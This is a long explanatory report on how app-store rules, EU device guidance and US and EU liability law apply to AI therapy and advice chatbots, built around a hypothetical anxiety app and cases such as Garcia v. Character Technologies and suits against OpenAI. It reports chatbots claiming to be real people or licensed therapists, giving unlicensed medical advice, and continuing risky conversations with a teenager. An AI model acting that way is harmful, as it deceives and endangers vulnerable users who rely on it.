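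In a rejection message posted on Apple's developer forum, in *App rejected*, Apple's reviewers explained that the rule is meant to give confidence that such apps "are qualified to provide these services" and will look after people's data. The developer who received it ran an investment app in India. He was registered with the country's financial bodies in his own name, and he said it would have been illegal for him to use a company account. Apple still wanted an organisation account, and another forum user told him to set up a company. The anxiety app's programmer could meet the same requirement with a company, without holding any credential.

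Google's *Play Console Requirements* similarly oblige developers of health apps to register as an organisation. They must supply a legal name, an address and a D-U-N-S number, a nine-digit identifier that the business data firm Dun & Bradstreet gives to companies. Selling the anxiety app as stress relief would probably not avoid this, because Google's *Health app categories and additional information* counts stress management apps as health apps. In practice, though, the store category that a developer picks matters. Bunk (2026), writing for a service that turns websites into apps, advises developers whom Google has rejected to form an organisation if the app really is about health, and otherwise to choose a category other than "Medical" or "Health & Fitness". The advice is honest, but a dishonest developer could also choose another category for an app that is about health.

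Registering a limited liability company costs about $50 to $500 in most American states, and the D-U-N-S number is normally free. Even $500 would be 1% of the anxiety app's monthly revenue. The programmer would be the company's owner and only employee, and registering it would not add to their knowledge of panic attacks.

A registered name and address help users and their regulators find the developer. But a limited company also helps to protect its owner's savings, so an injured subscriber may have fewer assets to claim against. Forming a company may also bring the programmer under Vermont's ban on AI therapy, which clearly covers companies but may not cover individuals.

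Apple's phrase about the entity "that provides the services" causes more trouble for people who work with real clinicians. In *White-label healthcare apps for multiple independent clinics*, a developer in India asks whether his software company may be the seller of an appointments app when independent clinics provide the care, or whether Apple expects each clinic to be the seller. This question doesn't arise for the anxiety app, because no clinic is involved and the programmer's company provides the service.

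### What "greater scrutiny" means

Apple's Rule 1.4.1 covers medical apps that could give inaccurate information, or that people could use for diagnosis or treatment. Apple "may" review these apps with "greater scrutiny", which it doesn't define. Developers have to disclose the data and method behind any claim to measure someone's health accurately, and Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. It also refuses any app that claims to measure blood pressure with only the phone's own sensors. Apps should remind users to check with a doctor before making medical decisions, and developers who have regulatory clearance should send Apple a link to it. The strict part of the rule applies only to measurements, so it doesn't cover a chatbot that mistakes a blood clot for jet lag.

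*Repeated Guideline 1.4.1 Rejections* describes the closest real case to the anxiety app. In it, the developer of an AI chat app reports that Apple repeatedly rejected the app for offering "medical advice or treatment without appropriate regulatory approval". The developer had removed any wording that suggested diagnosis or therapy and had added disclaimers. Apple's reviewers eventually cited, as an example of medical advice, a greeting that included the words "I'm here and ready to listen."

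This is only the developer's side of the dispute, and the developer never explained what else the app did, even when another forum user asked. The reviewers may have had good reason to think it was a therapy product despite its careful wording. But they asked for regulatory clearance, and the FDA doesn't clear wellness products, so if the app really was one, the developer had no document to send. Meanwhile, Earkick and Youper, whose chatbots did much more than offer to listen, stayed in Apple's store until April 2026.

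Apple has applied a much stricter test at least once. During the pandemic, its reviewers rejected a COVID-19 app because the seller was not "a recognized institution" such as a hospital, a university, an insurer or a government body, according to the rejection message in *COVID-19 Apps and the App Store policy is unclear 5.1.1*. One developer in that thread gave up, removed every reference to the disease and got the app published. The reviewers relied on rule 5.1.1(ix), so Apple can read "a legal entity that provides the services" as requiring a real health institution. Under that reading, the programmer's new company would not be enough, and the anxiety app would need a clinic or a university as its publisher.

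Reviewers have also applied the rule to an app for restaurant delivery drivers in Saudi Arabia. Its developer says in *App rejected under Guideline 5.1.1(ix)* that the app has nothing to do with any regulated service. The app does track drivers' locations, though, which may be why the reviewer rejected it.

Developers have trouble finding out the requirements in advance. In *Documents Required for an App Offering Online Psychological Consultations*, someone building an app for sessions with human psychologists asks whether Apple will need to see the therapists' licences. Apple's staff suggest booking an appointment with the review team. These forum threads show that a developer can read every published rule and still not know what the reviewer will ask for, but they can't show how often Apple's reviewers are inconsistent, because developers write to forums when something goes wrong.

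### Dose calculators

Only one rule in either store comes close to a test of competence, and it covers only drug dose calculators. Apple's rule 1.4.2 requires these calculators to come from the drug's manufacturer, a hospital, a university, a health insurer, a pharmacy or another "approved entity", or to have approval from the FDA or a foreign counterpart. The restriction dates from September 2016, according to Out-Law's *Consumers will benefit from Apple's greater scrutiny of medical apps, says expert*.

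Apple's stated reason is that, given the potential harm to patients, it needs to be sure someone will support and update the app over the long term. This is a sensible concern, and long-term support is the part of competence that failed with Tessa. But Apple treats the type of institution as evidence of competence and doesn't describe any test of the calculator itself. A hospital's calculator therefore meets the rule even if it has a bug, but a flawless one that a nurse publishes alone doesn't.

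A small developer needs an institutional partner or a regulator's approval. In the forum post *Medical Calculator Approval*, DougMartin describes the rejection of an app that performed a few standard medical calculations, including doses. The developer could see dozens of published dose calculators that didn't appear to meet this requirement either, and Apple answered a query with what looked like a boilerplate reply. An Apple employee on the forum recommended a one-to-one consultation. The other apps may have had partners or clearances that customers couldn't see, or reviewers may have missed that they didn't qualify.

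To get clearance, developers would have to file a submission like UpDoc's for a product that might sell for a few dollars. Family doctors who prescribe every day, as Blashki presumably does, would have to persuade Apple that their practice was an approved entity. These requirements keep out careless amateurs, but also some of the people best able to check an app's answers.

Apple wrote its rule on dose calculators years before general chatbots could calculate doses. If a subscriber asks the anxiety app how much of a sedative is safe and the model replies with a number, the app has worked as a dose calculator. Only the programmer's system prompt prevents this, and a reviewer would have to think of asking about doses to find the problem.

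### Permission to send data to an AI company

Apple changed rule 5.1.2(i) in November 2025 to cover AI by name. Developers must clearly disclose when they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and get explicit permission first. Digital Watch's *New guidelines by Apple curb how apps send user data* describes this as a way to give users more control as AI features spread. The anxiety app sends every message to a model provider, so it needs a screen that explains this and has a button to agree. The screen might take an hour to build, and it is worth having because a subscriber could easily think the conversation stays on the phone.

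The privacy policy must also confirm that any third party will protect the data as well as the app promises to. A programmer who sent real conversations through Gemini's free tier, where Google's human reviewers may read them, could not honestly confirm that. Apple's reviewers can read the policy but can't see which tier the programmer's server uses.

Apple's rules on research are stricter than American law was in Koko's case. Rule 5.1.3 requires developers to get approval from an independent ethics board for health-related research on people, and to provide proof if Apple asks. A test like Koko's, run inside an iPhone app, would arguably have needed that approval.

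### The medical device declaration

On March 26, 2026, Apple began requiring developers to state whether a health app is a regulated medical device, and the answer appears on the app's store page. According to Apple's *Declare regulated medical device status*, the requirement covers apps available in the European Economic Area, Britain or the United States whose category is Health & Fitness or Medical. It also covers apps whose developers reported "frequent" medical or treatment information in the age-rating questionnaire. New apps needed an answer immediately. Existing apps have until early 2027, after which Apple will refuse their updates, according to MacRumors' *Apple Requires App Developers to Declare Regulated Medical Device Status*.

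A developer who selects "Yes" must supply a statement of the app's use, a link to the instructions, safety warnings and, in the EU and the United States, a registration number, while one who selects "No" only has to click "Save".

The weak point is Apple's guidance on how to choose. Its help page has a list for working out whether an app is a regulated medical device, but every item describes an app that already has its paperwork: FDA clearance, an entry in the FDA's database, a European or British certificate, or the maker's own certification under the device rules. If the programmer sold the anxiety app as a treatment for panic attacks without ever contacting a regulator, none of the items would apply, and they would select "No" if they followed the list. The label separates authorised devices from everything else, so an app sold in breach of device law gets the same label as a step counter.

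ORCHA's *Apple's new medical device labels* objects that the system depends on self-declaration. ORCHA has an interest in saying so because its business is reviewing health apps, but the criticism is fair. The penalty of blocked updates is also mild for a product like this one, because the app stays in the store and the programmer can still change the system prompt and the model. A subscriber who knows what "No" means does at least learn that no regulator has approved the app as a treatment.

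### Google's disclaimer

Google introduced its own declaration in 2024, when its *Policy preview* announced that developers would have to attest to any health features in their apps. Under its *Health Content and Services* policy, makers of regulated devices must declare them and provide proof of approval on request. Every other health app must carry a disclaimer that it is "not a medical device" and does not diagnose, treat, cure or prevent any condition. All health apps must remind users to consult a professional.

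The disclaimer that Google requires of every unapproved health app helps keep the app out of American regulators' reach, because a store page is evidence of intended use. The maker of a chatbot that treats panic attacks, for example, has to state that it does not treat them. Advertising that promised treatment could still undo this protection.

Google also bans health functions that are misleading or potentially harmful. Enforcing this ban would have kept the AI Doctor out of Google's store, where it had about five million downloads. Google recommends as good practice, but does not require, that developers who make health claims disclose the evidence behind them, the intended users and the risks. These disclosures would give a subscriber far more information than the disclaimer does.

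Google's own rules are also inconsistent. Google lists symptom checkers as an ordinary type of medical app in its store, but its Gemini API terms forbid developers to provide medical advice. A developer can therefore offer a symptom checker in Google's store, but not one that runs on the Gemini API.

### What a reviewer can and cannot check

The table sets out the published rules of both stores as they would affect the anxiety app.

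| Question | Apple | Google Play |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes it? | An organisation, for regulated fields or sensitive data | An organisation with a D-U-N-S number |
| Is it an approved device? | Developer declares, and the answer appears on the store page | Developer declares, with proof on request |
| What warning do users get? | A reminder to see a doctor | The same, plus "not a medical device" |
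| Where does the data go? | Privacy policy, and consent for third-party AI | Privacy policy and disclosure |
| Does a clinician work on it? | No rule | No rule |
| Is the advice good? | "Greater scrutiny" | Ban on harmful functions, with no published test |

Reviewers can compare a company's name with a database and check for a disclaimer. Even these checks can fail, since Apple approved Kapoor and colleagues' breathing app despite its invented phone number. To judge an app's advice, a reviewer would need clinical training and a set of test conversations, and neither company says its reviewers have them.

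Apple has rules about changes made after approval. Rule 2.3.1(a) bars undocumented features and requires developers to describe product changes specifically, and Rijo reports that Apple added another rule on hidden features, 2.5.19, on October 16, 2026. If the programmer rewrote the system prompt so that the anxiety app began advising on medication, these rules would arguably require them to tell Apple, which could not see the change on its own.

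Another rule, 4.7, covers chatbots that are not built into the app's own code. It requires a filter for objectionable material, a way for users to report it and a timely response to those reports. The rule may not apply to an app that consists of a single chatbot. If it does, it provides modest monitoring, but the filter wouldn't catch a polite reply that congratulates a bulimic teenager on losing weight, and the teenager is unlikely to report it.

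Apple has mostly focused on other issues. None of its seven rule changes in October was to rule 1.4, which covers physical harm. In June the company tightened its rule on low-quality apps. MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026) reports that Apple won't accept new dating, flashlight or fortune-telling apps unless they are meaningfully different from or better than existing ones. Therapy chatbots are not among the examples, so on paper they face a lower bar than fortune-telling apps.

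### What the EU expects of the stores

In June 2025, the Medical Device Coordination Group, a committee of representatives of the EU member states, issued non-binding guidance on the duties to users of stores that offer apps that are medical devices. MDCG (2025) describes two roles a store can have. A store that only connects developers with users is an intermediary under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A store that takes over rights in an app and supplies it to users itself is a distributor, or an importer if the store is in the EU and the maker is not.

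Distributors and importers must make sure that apps comply with the device rules, but an intermediary has no general duty to monitor what it hosts. It must give people a way to report illegal apps, decide on the reports promptly, and obey regulators' orders to remove a product. It must also make its best efforts to ensure that developers have supplied the required information before they start selling, and afterwards randomly check official databases for products identified as illegal. The largest platforms must also assess and reduce the risks of their services every year. A store that offers only other companies' medical apps is an intermediary, so Apple and Google will usually have the lighter duties for these apps.

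*App Stores may be Subject to EU Medical Device Regulatory Frameworks* (2025), by the Irish law firm Matheson, argues that regulators must now consider investigating the stores as well as developers. Reports from the public may have an effect before any such investigation does. If the anxiety app promised European users a treatment without a notified body's certificate, a psychologist who noticed could report it, and Apple could no longer claim that it didn't know.

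MDCG also recommends that stores separate medical device apps from other health apps, and admit an app to the medical category only when its maker has given details such as the intended purpose, the warnings and a device identifier. Apple collects some of the same information through its declaration, but adds a label instead of a separate category. Neither arrangement affects the stress-relief version of the anxiety app.

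### Outside the stores

The eviction app's programmer can ignore these rules because the product is a website. Apple recommends this route to anyone who dislikes its terms: "For everything else there is always the open Internet." Listing the product in the app stores would do little except make it easier to find. Google's list of services that need an organisation account includes finance, health, government and private-network apps but not law, so a personal account would probably be enough.

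If Apple rejected the anxiety app, the programmer could also move it to the web. A coding agent could rebuild the chat screen for a browser and leave most of the rest unchanged. Apple doesn't review websites, although in the EU it applies rules 1.4.1 and 1.4.2 even to iPhone apps downloaded from rival marketplaces. The programmer would lose the people who find the app by searching the store for "anxiety", but would save the stores' commission, minus a payment firm's fees. Existing subscribers could continue the same conversations in their phone's browser.

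## Who is liable when a tool causes harm?

Licensing boards, device regulators, model providers and app stores mostly decide whether the programmer may sell the anxiety app. A person the app has already hurt needs to find someone who owes them compensation and can pay it.

Suppose a subscriber in Florida comes home from a long flight with a racing heart, chest pain and shortness of breath. The app has talked her through a dozen panic attacks, so it tells her this is another one and starts a breathing exercise. She goes to bed instead of going to the hospital. She has a pulmonary embolism. She survives, but her lungs are damaged and she can no longer do her job. Her losses come to $1 million.

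### Four routes to compensation

| Route | What she has to prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Someone owed her a duty of care, broke it and so caused the injury | No settled standard for a careful developer |
| Professional malpractice | A professional who had taken her on fell below the profession's standard | There was no professional |
| Product liability | A product was defective and the defect caused the injury | Courts disagree about whether software is a product |
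| Consumer protection | The seller deceived her or treated her unfairly | Often pays for lost money but not for injuries |

Negligence fits best, because it can apply to anyone. She would have to show that a reasonable developer would have done more, for example by sending a fixed emergency message whenever a user mentions chest pain. Her lawyer could point to the tests that research teams run on therapy chatbots, or to Anthropic's rule that a qualified person must review advice about an individual's symptoms. The stored conversation would also help her, because a record of what she typed and what the app replied is better evidence than two people's memories of a therapy session. But she would also have to prove that she would have gone to hospital if the app had told her to.

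The programmer's lawyer would answer that she ignored a disclaimer. Florida juries divide the fault among everyone involved, and since 2023 a person more than half to blame for their own injury has been barred from recovering damages. The legislature exempted medical negligence cases from that rule, so she might have a stronger claim if a doctor had carelessly given her the same advice.

Malpractice law compares a professional's work with what a competent colleague would have done. The anxiety app's programmer has no professional colleagues to be compared with, and the app carries a disclaimer that it doesn't offer therapy. The legal ethics lawyer Anthony Davis told Bloomberg Government that a malpractice claim needs "some kind of a contract", meaning an agreement to give the advice. OpenAI makes such an agreement harder to prove by telling users that it doesn't give legal advice.

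In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court considered a chiropractor who had treated a patient without a medical licence and allegedly left her paralysed. The court held that the missing licence did not in itself prove negligence, and that she had to show he lacked the care and skill of a qualified practitioner. The state later changed the law so that practising medicine without a licence counts as initial evidence of negligence. Under either rule, the maker of a chatbot that poses as a psychiatrist is more exposed to liability than the maker of one that doesn't, because it has invited comparison with a real psychiatrist.

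Hiring a psychologist would therefore change the quality of the app and also bring in someone who has a professional duty, could lose their licence and usually has malpractice insurance.

Product liability can be strict, which means the injured person has to prove that the product was defective but not that anyone was careless. Judges developed these rules for goods such as cars and water heaters. Consumer protection law is easier to use, and the FTC relied on it against DoNotPay. Florida's statute might get the subscriber her fees back, but it excludes claims for personal injury or death.

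The eviction app's users would have a harder time recovering damages. When a tenant loses a home because the app missed a deadline, the loss is usually purely financial, which American product liability law generally doesn't cover. The tenant could sue for negligence, but would have to show that a timely reply would have won the case.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The most important ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after ten months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, mostly figures from *Game of Thrones* but also one described as a licensed therapist. Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, all of whom asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's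 allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. In May 2025 Conway dismissed one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, and let the others go ahead.

Character Technologies had argued that its app was a service. Conway accepted that courts don't generally treat ideas and words as products, but held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from its design. Those claims were that the company did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and programmed its characters with human mannerisms such as stammering. Garcia had also complained about what the characters wrote, but the ruling does not extend product liability to that.

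This distinction would cause trouble for the Florida subscriber, because a sentence injured her. Her lawyer would have to trace the sentence back to a design choice, perhaps a system prompt instructing the model to be reassuring or the lack of an emergency message. The programmer wrote the prompt and could have added the message, so the argument is reasonable, but the defence would say that her complaint is really about words.

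On the negligence claim, Garcia conceded that the companies never had physical custody of her son, as a hospital does of a patient. Conway still found a duty of care, because the companies had released something that created a foreseeable risk and were in a position to control that risk. The same reasoning could apply to a programmer who has never met a subscriber.

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the whole suit. Conway let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, but she was "not prepared" at that stage to hold that the model's output was speech. She found that the defendants had likened the output to things such as video games without explaining why words put together by a language model are expression.

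The consumer protection claim survived because characters allegedly insisted they were real people. Garcia had also identified characters posing as psychologists, though she never alleged that her son believed his therapist was licensed. Conway noted that a buyer who never read a product's warning can't blame its wording for an injury. The anxiety app's subscriber would face the same problem if she scrolled past the disclaimer.

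Conway did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death, and her ruling does not bind other judges. A Character.AI spokesperson told Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all of the company's arguments. The company also pointed to safety features meant to prevent conversations about self-harm, according to The Star's *Google, AI firm must face lawsuit filed by a mother* (2025).

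### The programmer and the programmer's company

The Florida subscriber would sue the programmer's company first. Courts rarely let a claimant collect from the owner of a limited company personally. In *Garcia*, Conway explained that Florida law allows this only if the owner controlled the company so completely that it had no real existence of its own, used it fraudulently or for an improper purpose, and caused the injury by doing so. It is not enough that the company has a single owner. Conway postponed deciding whether Character Technologies' founders were personally liable so that Garcia could gather evidence.

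However, a company doesn't protect people from liability for their own carelessness. An employee who runs someone over in a company van can be sued personally, and the same reasoning applies to the programmer, who wrote the system prompt, chose the model and skipped the tests. So a lone developer gets less protection from a company than an investor does. A successful suit against the programmer may still recover little money, since most people don't have $1 million.

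The company may have even less. On the mid-priced model, the anxiety app makes a pre-tax profit of about $35,500 a month, but the programmer can normally withdraw it as income as it arrives.

### The model provider

The provider has far more money, so a lawyer would look hard for a way to include it in the suit. In *Garcia*, the plaintiff argued that Google was liable as the maker of a component. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in building the component into the finished product and this integration made the product defective.

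Garcia alleged that the model behind Character.AI was "invented and initially built at Google", and that Google had contributed intellectual property and supplied the computing power the app needed to run. Conway held that these allegations were enough to proceed, though she added that using technology Google had made public would not have been enough. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the component ruling historic. Google strongly disagreed, and said it had not created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, stresses how unusual the relationship was. Google had licensed the start-up's technology and hired back its key engineers.

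The anxiety app's provider has no such history with the programmer. It sells the same API to anyone with a credit card and took no part in the app's design. Conway also allowed a claim that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, partly because Google had tailored its services to that customer. She contrasted this with Twitter, whose services were open to the public on equal terms. The provider's API is much more like Twitter's service.

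The subscriber would do better to argue that the model itself was defective, because it mistook a well-known set of symptoms for panic. The provider would reply that it sold a general model, that the programmer had instructed the model in the system prompt to reassure anxious people, and that the provider's own policy required a qualified person to check such advice. That reply would be hard to rebut if the model gave the right answer without the system prompt, so her lawyer should run the same conversation with and without it.

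The provider's contract also protects it. Under the business terms OpenAI offered in 2025, customers had to cover its losses from claims about the applications they built, and OpenAI limited its liability to what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months. For the anxiety app, that limit would be about $84,000. But the subscriber never agreed to these terms, so they affect only what the provider and programmer owe each other. If she sued the provider and won, it could demand the money back from the programmer's company, which probably wouldn't have it.

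People who use ChatGPT directly have accepted OpenAI's terms, which include a rule against seeking licensed advice. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer interviewed by Bloomberg Government, thought OpenAI might countersue users who accused it of malpractice, on the grounds that they had broken this rule. He also doubted that the terms would be a sufficient defence. Minors can often cancel contracts they signed, and Garcia did so on her son's behalf.

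### The app store

Apple took 15% of the subscriber's fee, but she would probably recover nothing from the company. Its standard terms make the developer responsible for product liability claims. Apple can also rely on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that bars American courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided.

In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), users sued Apple after losing cryptocurrency through a fake wallet app that it had admitted to its store. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 protected Apple from the claim that it should have kept the app out, but not from claims about its own promises that the store was safe. To bring a claim that Section 230 doesn't block under this ruling, the subscriber would need to point to a promise that Apple made to her and broke.

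The law gives much less protection to whoever produced the chatbot's words, because it covers only information from someone else. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected this defence for chatbots. The programmer could still argue that the model provider wrote the reply, but an app that sends its own instructions with every message has helped to produce it.

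### What the subscriber would collect

Suppose she wins against both, and the jury puts 20% of the fault on her, 60% on the programmer's company and 20% on the provider. She is owed $800,000. But Florida has largely abolished joint liability, so each defendant pays only its own share. The provider pays $200,000. The company owes $600,000 but has only $40,000 in the bank. She ends up with $240,000, or 30% of what she is owed, before her lawyer's fee.

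Without the provider, she would collect $40,000, plus whatever she could get from the programmer personally. Many lawyers who work for a share of the winnings would turn that case down, so it might never reach a court.

### The settlements and the bankruptcy

On January 7, 2026, Garcia agreed to settle with Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Duffy, in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, reports that the defendants also settled four other cases. The cases were in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to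 settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Settling may have been best for the families, but it meant that no jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. The company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in the Character.AI Team's *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) and said it would wind down the platform if nobody bought it. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million.

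The lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy filing. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing that lists high costs before "potential litigation related liabilities". It also cites figures that 404 Media took from the chief executive's sworn statement. The company spent $56.1 million on computing in the first eight months of 2026 and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and its total monthly income had never exceeded $5.3 million.

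At an auction this month, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the Character.ai app with a bid that included $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that a judge will consider both sales on December 7 and 8. The cash totals $44.7 million, less than Character.ai's debts even before bankruptcy costs.

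Anyone with an injury claim against the company must now compete for that money. A bankruptcy filing halts most private lawsuits, and people with unsecured claims share whatever is left after secured lenders and certain other creditors are paid. In the Character.AI Team's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company asks to sell its assets "free and clear" of all claims, as far as the law allows. If the judge agrees, the new owner could run the same chatbots without being liable for earlier injuries. The filings Bot Mutiny reviewed did not address how the lawsuits would be treated.

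The users' conversations are for sale too. According to The News International, 42 state attorneys general have objected and want the buyer to keep the company's original privacy promises. The sale involves about 21 million American accounts, more than 2 million of which belong to minors. If the anxiety app failed, its most valuable asset might also be its stored conversations about people's panic and despair.

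Character Technologies ran out of money within two years of the first prominent suit, although it had investors, lawyers and 10 million downloads. A one-person company could shut down much sooner, even within a week.

### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI now faces several claims like Garcia's, some of them about professional advice. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* describes a man's suit alleging that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health struggles. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a claim by the parents of a woman with epilepsy, who allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it gave her a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures. The Florida pastor who blames ChatGPT for a delay in treating his embolism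 has a case very like the invented subscriber's, though he is suing a provider about its own chatbot.

Alleging unlicensed practice can help a plaintiff who had no professional relationship with OpenAI, because the plaintiff can argue that the company broke a law meant to protect patients. Several states treat the breach of a safety law as strong evidence of negligence, or as proof of it. The plaintiff must still prove what caused the injury.

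On October 15, 2026, Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* reported that eight attorneys general were seeking financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards. In *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, Arizona's attorney general accuses the company of misleading residents about ChatGPT's safety. Penalties normally go to the state rather than to the people who were hurt, but a state can continue a case that a family might settle. On October 16, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in San Francisco, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old.

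OpenAI gave its fullest defence in November 2025, in its answer to the lawsuit brought by Adam Raine's parents. It denied that ChatGPT had caused his death and said that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had got round its safeguards, and that OpenAI's terms barred anyone under 18 from using it without a parent's consent. A jury may find this persuasive, or may question why ChatGPT continued the conversations after detecting the danger so many times.

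No court is yet known to have held a chatbot company liable for an injury. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families in San Francisco as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. The closest case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), was over a small financial loss. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The airline was in the programmer's position because it offered the chatbot to customers.

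### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European law is about to become much more favourable to injured people. The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, lawyers disputed whether software counted as a product. Under the new one, software is a product whether it runs on a phone or on a distant server, and the developer of an AI system counts as its manufacturer. The only software exemption is for free, open-source programs supplied outside commercial activity.

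An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, which for the anxiety app would mean the system prompt and any test results. If the company refuses, courts presume the product was defective. They also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. When the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely.

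A wellness label would help the programmer much less under the directive than it does with device regulators, because the directive covers stress-relief apps and medical devices alike. When courts judge whether a product is as safe as people are entitled to expect, they consider how the maker presented it, how people could foreseeably use it and what its intended users need. A maker can foresee that anxious people will describe chest pain to an anxiety app. The programmer would be in an even worse position selling the treatment version without a notified body's certificate, because the missing certificate could trigger the presumption of a defect.

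The programmer can't use a disclaimer to exclude this liability. Small companies aren't exempt either, so a one-person business owes an injured person as much as a large one.

The directive also covers makers of components, including software. A model provider could therefore be liable alongside the programmer, and an injured person could then recover the full amount from either. Under the Florida example's figures, the provider would owe the subscriber the full $800,000 instead of $200,000. The provider can avoid liability if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the programmer's instructions, so European cases may also depend on whether the defect came from the model or the system prompt.

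A provider or developer outside the EU is liable in the same way. Because a judgment against an American can be hard to collect, the directive lets the injured person claim instead from an importer or an authorised representative in the EU. An Ohio programmer with a few hundred German subscribers might have neither. When there is neither, distributors can become liable if they fail to identify a responsible business within a month of being asked. The same rule applies to an online marketplace only if it gives the average consumer the impression that it supplies the product itself or controls the seller, which Apple and Google would dispute.

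A version of the anxiety app released before December 9 stays under the old law. But an update that substantially changes the app counts as a new release, so replacing the model next spring could bring the app under the new law.

It is seriously uncertain whether the new directive covers harmful advice from a chatbot. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that bad advice doesn't make a newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise excludes mere information. A chatbot's reply is also information, but the software produces it for one person, and producing such replies is its purpose. If courts treated these replies like a newspaper column, the directive would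 cover little of what chatbots do, so they will probably resist that reading, although none has ruled on it.

### Can the programmer buy insurance?

No general law requires the anxiety app's maker to have insurance, although insurance is often the only way an injured person can collect a court award. Ordinary business policies are poorly suited to these tools. General liability insurance covers bodily injury, but insurers often exclude professional services. In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude injuries connected with generative AI. Technology companies usually buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers customers' financial losses from faulty software but often excludes bodily injury.

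It is possible that neither kind of policy would cover the subscriber's embolism. The eviction app is easier to insure under the second kind, because a tenant's loss is mostly financial. However, an insurer might refuse to pay if a court found that the app had practised law without a licence.

Some insurers offer better-fitting policies. Beazley, an insurer in the Lloyd's of London market, sells digital health companies a single policy that covers medical liability, technology errors and data breaches. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Since 2025, Armilla has sold cover through Lloyd's that pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when assessed. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own safety standard before arranging cover.

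These insurers mostly want evidence of testing, supervision and security before they agree a price. Because they lose money if the product is bad, they take on some of the role that the expert buyer used to play. The anxiety app's programmer has no test results and no clinician, and could expect a refusal or a policy that excludes advice about symptoms. Falsely claiming in the application that a psychologist reviews the replies would be worse than having no policy, since the insurer can cancel the cover.

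Liability policies of this kind also tend to cover only claims made while the policy is in force. In Florida, the subscriber has two years to sue for negligence, but if the programmer closed the app and stopped paying the premium a month after the subscriber's embolism, the insurer would owe her nothing unless the programmer had reported her injury in time or paid for an extended reporting period.

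## Do the rules keep out tools that people need?

If a licensing law, a model provider or an insurer's refusal leads the programmer to close the anxiety app, its 5,000 subscribers will lose its good advice along with its bad. Some would find a therapist, but others pay $10 a month for the app because they can't afford one. Critics of credential rules say regulators compare such a tool with a good professional, while many of its users would otherwise have nobody to turn to.

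### Who goes without help

In 2024 about 61 million American adults had a mental illness, and nearly half of them got no treatment that year, according to the federal National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Many of these illnesses were mild, and some people didn't want treatment, so fewer than 30 million looked for care and failed to get it.

Legal help is scarcer. According to the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, low-income Americans get too little help, or none, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. The *Brief for Rebecca L. Sandefur and 31 Scholars as Amici Curiae* (2026), submitted to the Supreme Court by academics who study legal services, cites that figure and a survey of more than 10,000 people, which led to an estimate of 260 million civil justice problems a year, 120 million of them unresolved.

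Many people now ask a general chatbot instead. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 American adults in February and March. In the previous year, 29% had asked an AI tool about their physical health and 16%, or roughly 40 million adults, had asked about their mental health. Only 42% of those who asked about their mental health later saw a mental health professional, which leaves something like 25 million who didn't. That estimate is based on 234 respondents, so it could easily be off by several million. In June, KFF found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

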